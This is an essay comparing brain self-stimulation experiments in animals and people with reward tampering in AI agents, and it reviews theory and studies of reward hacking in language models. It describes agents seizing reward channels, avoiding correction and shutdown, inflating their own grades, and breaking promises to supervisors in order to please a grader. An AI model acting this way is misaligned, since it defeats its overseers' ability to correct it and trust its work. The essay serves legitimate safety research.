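Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, ran the best-known human experiments. He began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. Most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, and some kept their electrodes for years. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's 1972 paper on a patient he called B-19, a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and depression who agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana.

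Heath gave B-19 a push-button device for limited periods. The man stimulated his septal area 1,200 times in one three-hour session, 1,500 times in another and 900 in a third, and he protested whenever Heath took the device away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)" as well as sexual arousal. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) also report euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

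The experiment was meant to make B-19 heterosexual. Heath showed him a pornographic film, then paid a prostitute to have sex with him and stimulated his brain while they did. B-19 was in custody, so he was in a poor position to refuse. Heath also tested a "brainwashing" drug for the CIA on a human prisoner and denied it for decades, according to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people's brains*. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that accounts of Heath's research were nearly all admiring for almost 20 years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s. Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, told History News Network that she thinks people now judge him too much by later standards. American psychiatry still classified homosexuality as a disorder at the time, which helps explain why Heath's colleagues tolerated the experiment, but doesn't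 make B-19's consent any freer.

The data are weak too. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of using no proper controls and of reading what he wanted into his results. B-19 also had reason to tell Heath what Heath hoped to hear. The count of B-19's button presses is harder to dismiss, but 1,200 in three hours is 400 an hour, well below the rates of the most driven rats. In Rossi and Stutz's experiment, all three rats with electrodes in the septal region kept eating and drinking.

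The clearest human case of compulsion came from ordinary medical treatment. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes the description. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to increase the current. She sometimes begged others to limit her access to it, but always demanded it back soon afterward. During two years of compulsive use, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and spells of almost complete inactivity.

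This single case shows that self-stimulation can take over a person's life, but not how often it does. It also doesn't identify the circuit responsible, because the current increased glucose use in both halves of the brain.

### Did the current feel good?

Berridge and others doubt that electrodes like these produced much pleasure. One reason is that the woman begged others to take her stimulator away, which people rarely do with something they simply enjoy. Another of Heath's patients, a man with narcolepsy, had a portable stimulator that counted his presses over 17 weeks. He used the septal button most. José Delgado described the case in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. The man said the button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him a practical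 reason to press it. Heath concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* that patients will stimulate themselves at high rates for reasons other than pleasure.

Laboratory animals sometimes had mixed reactions too. Olds describes experiments by Warren Roberts in which animals pressed rapidly for stimulation at certain sites but fled the box if they found a way out. Olds thought the current excited opposing neurons that would not normally be active together.

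The brain's anatomy also makes it easier for an electrode to produce wanting than liking. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes small "hedonic hotspots" where an opioid injection makes rats lick their lips more at sugar. The one in the accumbens is about a cubic millimeter, less than a tenth of the structure. Almost everywhere else in the accumbens, the same injection makes rats eat more without increasing their signs of liking. The accumbens hotspot also seems to depend on another in the ventral pallidum, because blocking opioids there can prevent the increase in liking while leaving much of the increase in wanting.

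Olds found that electrical stimulation was rewarding at a quarter to a third of the points he tested. If stimulating all of these points produced pleasure, the brain should have much larger pleasure areas than the hotspots Berridge and his colleagues have found. But researchers located the hotspots with drugs and sweet tastes, whereas an electric current can travel along fibers to distant areas, so some electrodes may well have activated the hotspots from elsewhere. B-19 may have felt real pleasure, but his pressing isn't good evidence of it, because the narcoleptic man pressed often too.

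### Mice that kept going despite shocks

An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, but optogenetics lets a mouse switch on its own dopamine neurons and little else. Mice quickly learn to do this. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that the mice didn't slow down over time as they do when working for food. (This is a different Rossi.) When the researchers changed the number of lever presses needed for each pulse, the mice adjusted their pressing rate to match, which suggests that they were trying to keep the stimulation at a certain rate.

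This is also the closest anyone has come to adding Redish's surge to a real brain, since the laser drives the neurons that carry the prediction error. If learning couldn't cancel the laser's effect, the value of the lever should have climbed throughout training. But *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014) found that mice quickly pressed less once the laser stopped working. This is weaker evidence against Redish than it seems. With a learning rate of 0.1, 22 unrewarded presses remove 90 percent of any value, so a lever valued at ten times its true worth would take only 22 more presses to fall to the same level as one valued correctly.

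In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested whether mice would keep stimulating their own dopamine neurons despite punishment. The mice poked their noses into a hole to trigger laser pulses that stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. After 11 training sessions of an hour each, the researchers added a half-second foot shock to every third pulse for three days. Fifty percent of the mice in two groups and 30 percent in two others carried on, while the rest soon gave up most of their stimulation.

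Yang and colleagues compare these figures with the 20 to 50 percent of people in clinical populations who become compulsive. The similarity may not mean much, because the share of persistent mice presumably depends on the strength of the shock, which was mild. The mice also had no other reward to work for.

The persistent mice didn't seem to want the laser more than the others did. In a test where each pulse required more pokes than the last, they gave up at about the same point. They also reacted just as quickly to a hot surface, so they could feel pain. But they had taken more stimulation during training, and their superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps animals react to threats, responded less to the shocks. When the researchers suppressed this region with a drug that acted only on modified neurons, the number of persistent mice rose from 6 to 16 out of 20. When they activated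 it in another group, the number fell from 12 to 7 out of 24. Chance could partly explain the fall, since animals chosen for an extreme result often behave less extremely when retested, but the rise is too large to explain easily that way.

In Rossi and Stutz's rats, the outcome depended on where the electrode was. In Yang's mice, the laser always targeted the same neurons, and the outcome seems to have depended on how strongly harm deterred each mouse. An engineer who kept an agent's wanting at a normal level could therefore still make it compulsive by having it respond too weakly to penalties.

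### When self-stimulation takes over

Someone else gave all these animals and patients direct access to their reward circuits. The rats also needed help finding it, so Olds put the pedal where they would step on it by accident. A software agent has no such access unless its builders let it change the code or memory that holds its reward. Some agents do have broad control of the machines they run on, but that alone doesn't show that they would use it to change their reward.

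Rossi and Stutz attribute their rats' choice partly to speed, because the current arrived the moment the lever went down, while food took longer to collect and eat. An agent that overwrote its reward would similarly get it sooner than one that had to finish a task first. This would matter more if the agent heavily discounted future rewards.

Natural rewards usually become less appealing with repetition, so an animal turns to its other needs. Brain stimulation often keeps its appeal, though this depends on where the electrode is. One of Olds's rats, with a septal electrode, pressed the lever 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access all day. In an ordinary AI system, the thousandth unit of reward counts as much as the first unless a programmer decides otherwise, and the system doesn't need to stop to sleep.

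Most of these experiments took place in bare boxes or hospital wards, where there was little else to do. None of them systematically varied how many alternatives the animals had, so it's unclear how much this mattered. Food and water weren't enough to draw half of Rossi and Stutz's rats away from stimulation. But in a machine, the effect of alternatives is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent's reward can't exceed 1 point per step. If the agent gets 0.9 by doing its job, tampering can add at most 0.1 per step. If the job is so hard that the agent gets only 0.05, tampering can add up to 0.95. Without a cap, the agent could write in a number far larger than any reward it could get by doing its job.

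Punishment stopped at least half of Yang's mice. It worked because the shock reached them through their feet, which the laser didn't control. Many AI agents receive rewards and penalties as a single number. An agent that overwrote that number would also erase any penalty for tampering with it. To have an effect, the penalty would have to come before the tampering succeeded, or by a route the agent couldn't change.

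## Whether a brain-like agent would seek its own reward signal

Olds's rats found their pedal by accident, but a capable AI agent could find its reward signal by studying its own code. It might identify the number that serves as its reward and correctly predict what would happen if it changed that number. Whether it would then make the change depends on how it chooses between plans.

### Predicted reward and learned value

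Suppose an agent earns 10 points a day for sorting mail. It knows it would get 100 a day if it seized its reward channel. It has never done this or anything like it, so its value function gives the plan a value of 0.

A *reward maximizer* picks the plan that it predicts will bring the most reward. It predicts 100 for seizing the reward channel and 10 for sorting mail, so it seizes the channel. A *value-guided agent* picks the plan that its current value function rates highest. It keeps sorting mail because its value function rates that at 10 and seizing the channel at 0, even though it also predicts that seizing the channel would bring more reward. Byrnes thinks that people are value-guided and that brain-like AI agents would be too.

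If a bug gives the value-guided agent control of its reward channel for a day, the agent gets 100 points where its value function predicted 0, so the prediction error is 100. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of tampering rises to 50, five times the value of sorting mail, and the agent will seize the channel the next time it can. With a learning rate of 0.05, the value would rise to 5 after one such accident, 9.75 after two and 14.3 after three, so the agent would need three accidents before it preferred tampering to sorting mail.

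Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels mostly indifferent about taking it. He thinks this is because the process that sets his values learns a lot from experience and very little from hearsay or neuroscience papers. This would explain why people get addicted to cocaine by using it and not by reading about it.

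But people who get addicted to a drug have usually taken their first dose on purpose, because they were curious, their friends were taking it, or they had heard that it felt good. A machine could have similar motives. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes mentions that a curiosity drive makes misalignment worse. A curious agent might open its reward channel on purpose, just to see what happens.

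An agent that learns from its imagination might not need a real trial. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an earlier essay by Byrnes, describes an agent with both a value function and a *reward model*, which predicts the reward at each step. The agent can imagine carrying out a plan and, if the two disagree, correct one to match the other. If the mail sorter's reward model included the 100 points the sorter had read about, imagining the theft once could raise the plan's value to 50, as the bug did. Byrnes assumes that the reward model learns only from rewards the agent has actually received, so it would predict no special reward for the theft. His assumption may be roughly true of people, but an engineer who wanted an agent to learn faster could let its reward model learn from text.

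### The delusion box

Most theoretical work predicting that capable agents will tamper with their rewards is about reward maximizers. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. At first the box passes the agent's observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them with anything. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealized agents would use it.

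A reinforcement learning agent, whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1, would program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. It would do this once it was sure enough that the box existed. If it assigns the box a probability P and would otherwise earn an average reward of r, then using the box is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better whenever

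P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that earns no reward would use the box by the time it was 50 percent sure the box was real, and an agent that earns a reward of 0.9 would use it by the time it was 91 percent sure. A well-rewarded agent has less to gain, but any agent with less than perfect reward would use the box given enough evidence that it was real.

An agent built to reach a goal would show itself a fake success if that took fewer steps than a real one. An agent built to predict its observations would feed itself observations that are easy to predict. Only an agent built to gain knowledge would mostly avoid faking its observations, since it can't learn about the world from images it made up.

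Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent needs to fake only its reward, so it can still see the world and reason about it. They then consider a world that can alter the agent's code. There, an agent that already receives the maximum reward can lose it only if something changes its code. In the simplified case they analyze, this agent's best strategy is identical to that of an agent built solely to survive.

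These agents are mathematical ideals with unlimited computing power. Ring and Orseau define the reinforcement learning agent as one that maximizes future reward, and they show what such an agent would do if it existed. They don't show that training would produce one.

### A test with a piece of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to close part of this gap in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their agent has to learn its goal from the rewards it gets. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, gives a simple example in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, and a camera passes this number to the agent as its reward.

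The agent can explain its past rewards as matching either the number on the box or the number the camera saw. To test which is right, it can write a 1 on a piece of paper and hold it in front of the camera. Its reward will then be 1 whatever the box displays, so the agent will conclude that its reward matches what the camera sees. No test could lead it to the opposite conclusion, because every reward reaches it through the camera.

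The test is worthwhile for an agent that plans far ahead. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by improving the world and thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the camera determines its reward. The test loses it 0.6 if the camera doesn't, but gains it 0.4 on every later step if the camera does. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 4 and the expected loss is about 0.6. An agent that looked only 10 steps ahead would expect to gain just 0.04, so it wouldn't run the test. Cohen and colleagues consider a short planning horizon as one remedy, though they have concerns about it.

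Cohen and colleagues' argument rests on six assumptions. The agent must be able to think of explanations for its rewards at least as well as a person can, and it must weigh what it could gain and lose by testing them. It must not have a strong built-in bias toward the explanation its designers intended. Testing must require giving up little reward. The last two assumptions are that an agent with enough available actions can probably do anything that theory doesn't rule out, and that an advanced agent can beat weaker ones in a contest. They conclude that the agent would endanger humanity, because it could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might interfere, and so would compete with us for all the energy on Earth.

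The assumption about bias matters most for a brain-like agent. People receive rewards through their nervous systems all their lives, but few conclude that they care about the nervous system itself. People seem to learn in a way that leads them to value food and friends over the signals these produce.

### Why an agent might not want reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with reward doesn't automatically make it want reward. He says reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting litter in a bin, the computations that made it notice litter and head for the bin grow stronger. The robot may later learn that a number in its memory caused this strengthening, but still care about litter rather than the number.

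In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes similarly concludes that a brain-like agent and its learning process together tend toward higher reward, but the agent by itself pursues what it has come to want. He pictures the learning process as a little demon that edits the agent's desires. If the agent assigns something a desirability of 10 and it delivers −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The demon doesn't understand the world or know where rewards come from.

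He gives three reasons why the demon might not make the agent want the reward signal itself. First, if credit goes mainly to whatever came slightly before an unexpected reward, the signal arrives too late to get much of it. Second, learning may favor simple sensory patterns, such as a sweet taste, over abstract ideas, such as activity in one's own dopamine neurons. He calls the third reason "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and learns only years later that candy sets off certain signals in the brain. By then, candy already predicts the reward, so, as with blocking in rats, no prediction error is left to make the signals attractive.

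Blocking works only while the agent gets the reward it expects. When the mail sorter controls its reward channel for a day and gets 100 points, it has a prediction error of 100 while it is thinking about seizing the channel. Finders keepers can therefore stop an agent from wanting the signal behind its ordinary rewards, but it can't stop the agent from becoming addicted once it has tampered with the channel.

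Cohen disagrees with Turner. He imagines putting an agent into one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, the agent has to work out what produces reward in each new game and do more of it. Cohen thinks an agent that is good at this in general must be trying to get reward. He also thinks human restraint is weak evidence about machines, because evolved instincts may keep us from pursuing reward at any cost, and a machine might lack them. Byrnes would answer that such instincts work largely through the reward function. For example, evolution made heights frightening, and people then learn to avoid cliffs.

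Cohen is probably right that a very flexible agent must keep track of where its rewards come from. But an agent can use reward as a clue to what it should do without valuing reward above everything else. People who take up a new video game pay close attention to the score, and most don't edit the file that stores it, though some do cheat.

An agent that doesn't want its reward signal can still hack its reward. Byrnes gives the example of a robot that gets reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The robot will probably come to want the button pressed, and will take control of the button from its supervisors if it can. It may not want to wirehead by breaking open the wall and shorting the wire, since that would destroy the thing it cares about.

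### Judging changes by the current reward function

A programmer could also build an agent that has no reason to tamper with its reward. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. A standard agent adds up the rewards it will receive, even if they come from a reward function that it acquires later. Schmidhuber's agent predicts the future and scores it with its current reward function. If that function rewards sorting mail, a future with the reward channel stuck at 100 scores nothing unless the mail gets sorted.

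Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designer wants diamonds and no rocks. By mistake, the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond, but a user standing in the grid will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the settings for rocks and diamonds. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, with room for all three in the goal area:

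| How the agent judges plans | What it does | Reward it gets per step | Reward its designer intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Sets both objects to +1 and collects all three | 3 | −1 |
| By its current reward function, allowing for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| By its current reward function, ignoring later changes to it | Lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

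Only the agent that gets the least reward does the job. The agent that avoids the user performs worst, even though it never touches its reward settings. It avoids the user because it expects that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, which would be bad by its current reward function. Having an agent judge plans by its current reward function therefore removes the motive to inflate reward, but it can add a motive to resist correction.

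The agent that ignores later changes to its reward function has neither motive, because it plans as though it will always have its current one. It has no reason to avoid the user, but it also won't protect a good reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues report analyses suggesting that Q-learning, the method Behzadan and colleagues used for their Snake agents, may naturally ignore such changes, while some versions of a related method called SARSA may plan for them.

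These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the reward function, the agent might change that function to convince them the agent would cooperate.

An agent that judges by its current reward function can still feed that function false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, suggested calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of directly from its sensors. A car that knew about the bug would also know that it hadn't arrived. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model of the world, but says that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone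 who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which could be difficult if those beliefs are patterns in a large neural network.

Byrnes makes a similar point about self-deception in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon wouldn't try to convince himself that a paper circle on his ceiling was the moon. He would judge that plan by what he cares about now, which is the real moon. But people do sometimes deceive themselves. For example, someone who badly wants to be healthy may avoid a medical test that could show that they aren't.

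Schmidhuber's design would protect the mail sorter better than a brain-like one:

| Agent | Score for seizing the channel before any trial | Score after one accidental trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | 100 | 100 |
| Value-guided agent with a learning rate of 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Agent that scores imagined futures with its current reward function | 0 | 0 |

In the model Byrnes describes, a brain can't run its reward function on situations it has only imagined. It has to learn values from experience, and that learning makes it vulnerable to addiction. A machine can often run its own reward function on an imagined outcome, so an engineer who copied the brain here would give up a useful safeguard. The safeguard isn't available when, for example, the reward is a person's approval, because the agent has no function to run and has to learn to predict the approval.

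### Weak and strong drives to wirehead

Byrnes distinguishes two degrees of wanting reward for its own sake. An agent with a *weak wireheading drive* prefers more reward, other things being equal, while one with a *strong wireheading drive* cares only about reward. He roughly equates the drive in people with the wish to feel good, and thinks nearly everyone has the weak form and almost no one has the strong one.

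Byrnes expects the same of brain-like AI. An agent automatically avoids the strong drive if learning has ever made it value anything besides reward, which is almost bound to happen. The weak drive is much harder to prevent. The agent will sometimes be thinking about its own reward when something good happens, and this will make the idea of reward a little more attractive. Byrnes suggests that a designer might be able to find the concept of reward in the agent's world model and fix its value at zero.

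Whether a weak drive stays harmless depends on how much reward is available. Suppose the mail sorter values its job at 10 and each point of expected reward at 0.01. Tampering for 100 points is then worth only 1, less than the job. If the agent could write in a million points, tampering would be worth 10,000. A person's weak wish to feel good may stay weak partly because the body limits how good anyone can feel. A designer could similarly cap the agent's reward, as long as the agent couldn't remove the cap. Byrnes also warns that an agent with a weak drive might modify itself to have a strong one.

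In Byrnes's model, the reward signal also guides thinking from moment to moment, so an agent whose signal was stuck at its maximum couldn't tell good plans from bad ones. (Ring and Orseau's agent can still plan because its reward doesn't guide its thinking in this way.) Byrnes thinks a wireheading agent would be useless but safe once it reached that state, and that the danger comes earlier, when it is still planning. It would realize that people will notice the tampering, shut it down and fix the fault. It would therefore do better to first secure its power supply, take control of its surroundings, or build another AI to guard it.

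How much the agent prepared before wireheading would depend on how far ahead it looked. Suppose wireheading gives 100 points per step, and the operators shut the agent down after 10 steps unless it first spends 20 steps making itself secure. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step values immediate wireheading at about 650 and securing itself first at about 120, so it wireheads at once and is shut down. With a factor of 0.999, the values are about 1,000 and 98,000, so it secures itself first. An agent as impulsive as the stereotypical addict would therefore be easier to stop than a patient one, but engineers usually want agents that can plan patiently.

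### Shaping desires too closely or too loosely

The mail sorter got hooked because it learned from its accident. A designer could prevent this by setting the learning rate of the agent's value function to zero once the agent valued sorting mail at 10. The agent could then control its reward channel for a whole day and still value doing so at 0. But if the post office later introduced a new sorting system, no amount of reward would teach the agent to prefer it.

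Byrnes describes this dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. As learning continues, an agent's desires match its reward function more and more closely, including any mistakes in the function. Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*, and it leads to reward hacking. For example, an agent rewarded for positive human feedback could eventually learn to get it by kidnapping people's families. In *under-sculpting*, learning stops or slows before the reward function has corrected the agent's desires, so the agent acts on goals that nobody quite intended, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

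Byrnes argues that stopping an agent's learning early could leave it with the wrong goal. Early stopping is the standard remedy for overfitting, in which a program learns the noise in its data after the main pattern. It works when the pattern is simpler than the noise, but Byrnes doubts that good goals are simpler than bad ones. For example, "don't mislead people" doesn't seem simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", because an agent has to model what others believe to follow either rule. He expects an agent to learn the bad rule first, because people visibly get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them.

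Byrnes is more interested in stopping some updates and allowing others. He thinks human compassion works partly this way, which may be why people don't usually learn to stop caring about friends who are out of sight. A designer could also choose a desire directly. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* proposes finding a concept such as "human flourishing" in the agent's world model, making it extremely attractive to the agent, and preventing any other desire from competing with it. The agent could still plan and acquire knowledge without changing what it wants.

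The designer would have trouble confirming that they had found the right concept. A pattern of activity that looks like "human flourishing" might represent a person saying those words in a video. Even the right concept could have strange implications as the agent learned more. Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, which fits some of our ideas about helpfulness and conflicts with others. A person can think about such a case until their moral reactions settle it. An AI without those reactions would have only the concept to go on, and might extend it in ways that no person would.

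A reader of the essay pointed out that language models such as Claude can already reason carefully about unusual moral cases, using intuitions learned from human writing. Byrnes anticipated this objection and thinks most of those cases aren't truly new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. It is also unclear how bad the results would be if an AI's goals drifted this way. Some researchers expect a future merely worse than it could have been, and others expect human extinction. Byrnes leans toward the second group but admits he has no crisp argument for it.

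A moderate amount of learning won't necessarily avoid both dangers. The mail sorter's desires could be over-sculpted in its daily work, where it has learned every loophole, and still be under-sculpted for situations it hasn't met, where its goals are untested.

### Whether human abstinence is reassuring

Most people never try heroin, even though they have heard how good it feels. This is some good news about brain-like AI, because it shows that an intelligent agent can understand a powerful reward and leave it alone. The delusion-box argument would not lead us to expect that of a reward maximizer.

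The risk is higher for agents that have already tried the reward. Most people who try heroin don't become addicted, but enough do to make a first dose very risky. People who abstain also benefit from having seen or heard about other people's addictions. The first agent with access to its own reward channel would have no such examples among its own kind.

A large group of AI agents could have the opposite problem if they shared what they learned. Suppose 1,000 copies of the mail sorter all use the same value function, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per month of accidentally gaining control of its reward channel. The chance that at least one does so in a given month is 63 percent. If the resulting update spreads to the other copies, they will all want to tamper with their reward channels, whereas a dose of heroin trains only the brain of the person who takes it.

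An agent that can avoid experiences that would corrupt its desires can also avoid experiences meant to correct them. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them, and he calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*. The agent in the grid world does much the same thing when it stays away from the user, but the experience it avoids is the one its designer planned to use to correct what it wants.

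People who take naltrexone or disulfiram change their own rewards, and an AI that could edit its own code might do so more thoroughly. A patient can discuss disulfiram with a doctor and stop taking it, but an AI might make its change permanent before anyone noticed, for example by setting its own learning rate to zero.

Byrnes expects most capable agents to resist changes to their desires, because an agent will usually do worse at a long-term project if it stops caring about the project. Someone leading a years-long campaign to prevent nuclear war wouldn't take a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. Byrnes considers this tendency strong but not inevitable. People often welcome the ways their desires change with age, and an AI might similarly come to approve of the process that corrects it.

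However, people welcome only some changes to what they want. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind someday coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A brain-like AI with the same attitude would accept correction on minor matters but resist it on the goals it cared about most, where a mistake by its designers would do the most harm.

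## Reward hacking in AI systems that were not copied from the brain

An AI doesn't need human drives to hack its reward. In 2016, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could steer in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

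The agent had correctly learned that the lagoon was the best place to get points, so the fault was in the reward.

Most recent studies use language models, which first learn to predict human text and often go through reinforcement learning afterward. These models are harder to compare with people because a lot of that text is by or about people who cheat, gamble or take drugs. If a model behaves like an addict, its training may have given it something like an urge, or it may just have learned from the text how addicts behave.

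### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a way to set their own reward, the software equivalent of Olds's pedal. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "self-grade" condition, the grade was the reward. Training ran for 500 rounds and made the model more likely to repeat outputs that had earned more than the recent average.

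When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95, but the summaries' accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

The models gave inflated grades even when higher grades did not increase their reward. On summaries, the gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 in the self-grade condition and about 0.55 in the honest condition. If the honest models summarized about as well as the control models, their average grade was about 0.75. Using the grade as the reward then raised it by only about 0.2, and the rest of the increase in the gap came from worse summaries. The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the self-grade condition. Mistral still scored 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

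Human text may partly explain why the grades started out generous, but the reward clearly pushed them higher. The model needed no planning or curiosity for this, because every attempt included a grade, so it was bound to learn the effect of a high one. It also sacrificed nothing, since its only reward was the grade, not the quality of the summary, whereas Rossi and Stutz's rats gave up food and water they needed.

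In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a model set its own reward less directly. After each answer, the small model Qwen3.5-2B named a reward from 0 to 9 for what it had written. That number served as the reward for the answer only. The reply containing the number earned reward just for being valid, so the model had no direct incentive to name a higher number. Zhong ran this 60 times with different random seeds, using prompts mostly about the model itself.

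One run learned to fill its answers with praise for their own quality, which is a reward hack. Others ended in declarations of love for the universe, loyalty to a political party, or strings of hyphenated nonsense. The rats with electrodes in their medial forebrain bundles behaved much more alike. Zhong calls the work a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices, but the variety of results still counts against the idea that all systems with control over their own reward will end up behaving the same way.

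Researchers have had mixed success in getting models to learn other hacks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with different loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering, and models often learned to exploit them without being told to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports more difficulty than expected. The group built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, but the Qwen 3 models it trained tended not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily after training on examples of cheating. A flawed reward makes hacking possible, but how far the habit spreads seems to depend on what the model was like beforehand.

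### Models that follow the grader

In commercial training, an automated *grader* usually scores a model's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that always skips difficult tests may be hacking its reward out of habit, without knowing that a grader exists. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior.

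The two are hard to tell apart by observing ordinary behavior, so the researchers changed what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies wrote code in the style they associated with the grader, they were following the grader over the user. The documents never showed an AI using either style, so the models had no example to imitate.

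Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents put other authorities in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the versions differed much less.

Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives results for a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without that tool:

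| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed honesty was to its advantage. That change is welcome, but it would presumably last only as long as the belief.

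These results are less reassuring than the example of Byrnes, who has only heard about cocaine and is indifferent to it. The o3 versions changed their behavior after training on text alone, without any reward for the new behavior. In this respect they were closer to the reward maximizer than to the value-guided agent. But the experiment tested only how they chose between styles of code and between ways to finish a task, not whether they would seize control of a reward channel they had read about.

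Training a model to cheat can also make it seek reward more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. For one style of code, the grader's supposed preference shifted the unmodified model's behavior by 33 percentage points and the trained version's by 86. A second model trained to hack, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less from its original, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit less thoroughly.

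Other leading models show related behavior. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software. They also cite two findings by Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the reward the model earned in training, so the representation had helped the model earn reward. However, awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than a choice to obey it.

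It isn't clear how general the o3 trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. Olmo may have had too little of the right kind of training, or the effect may depend on something specific to o3.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

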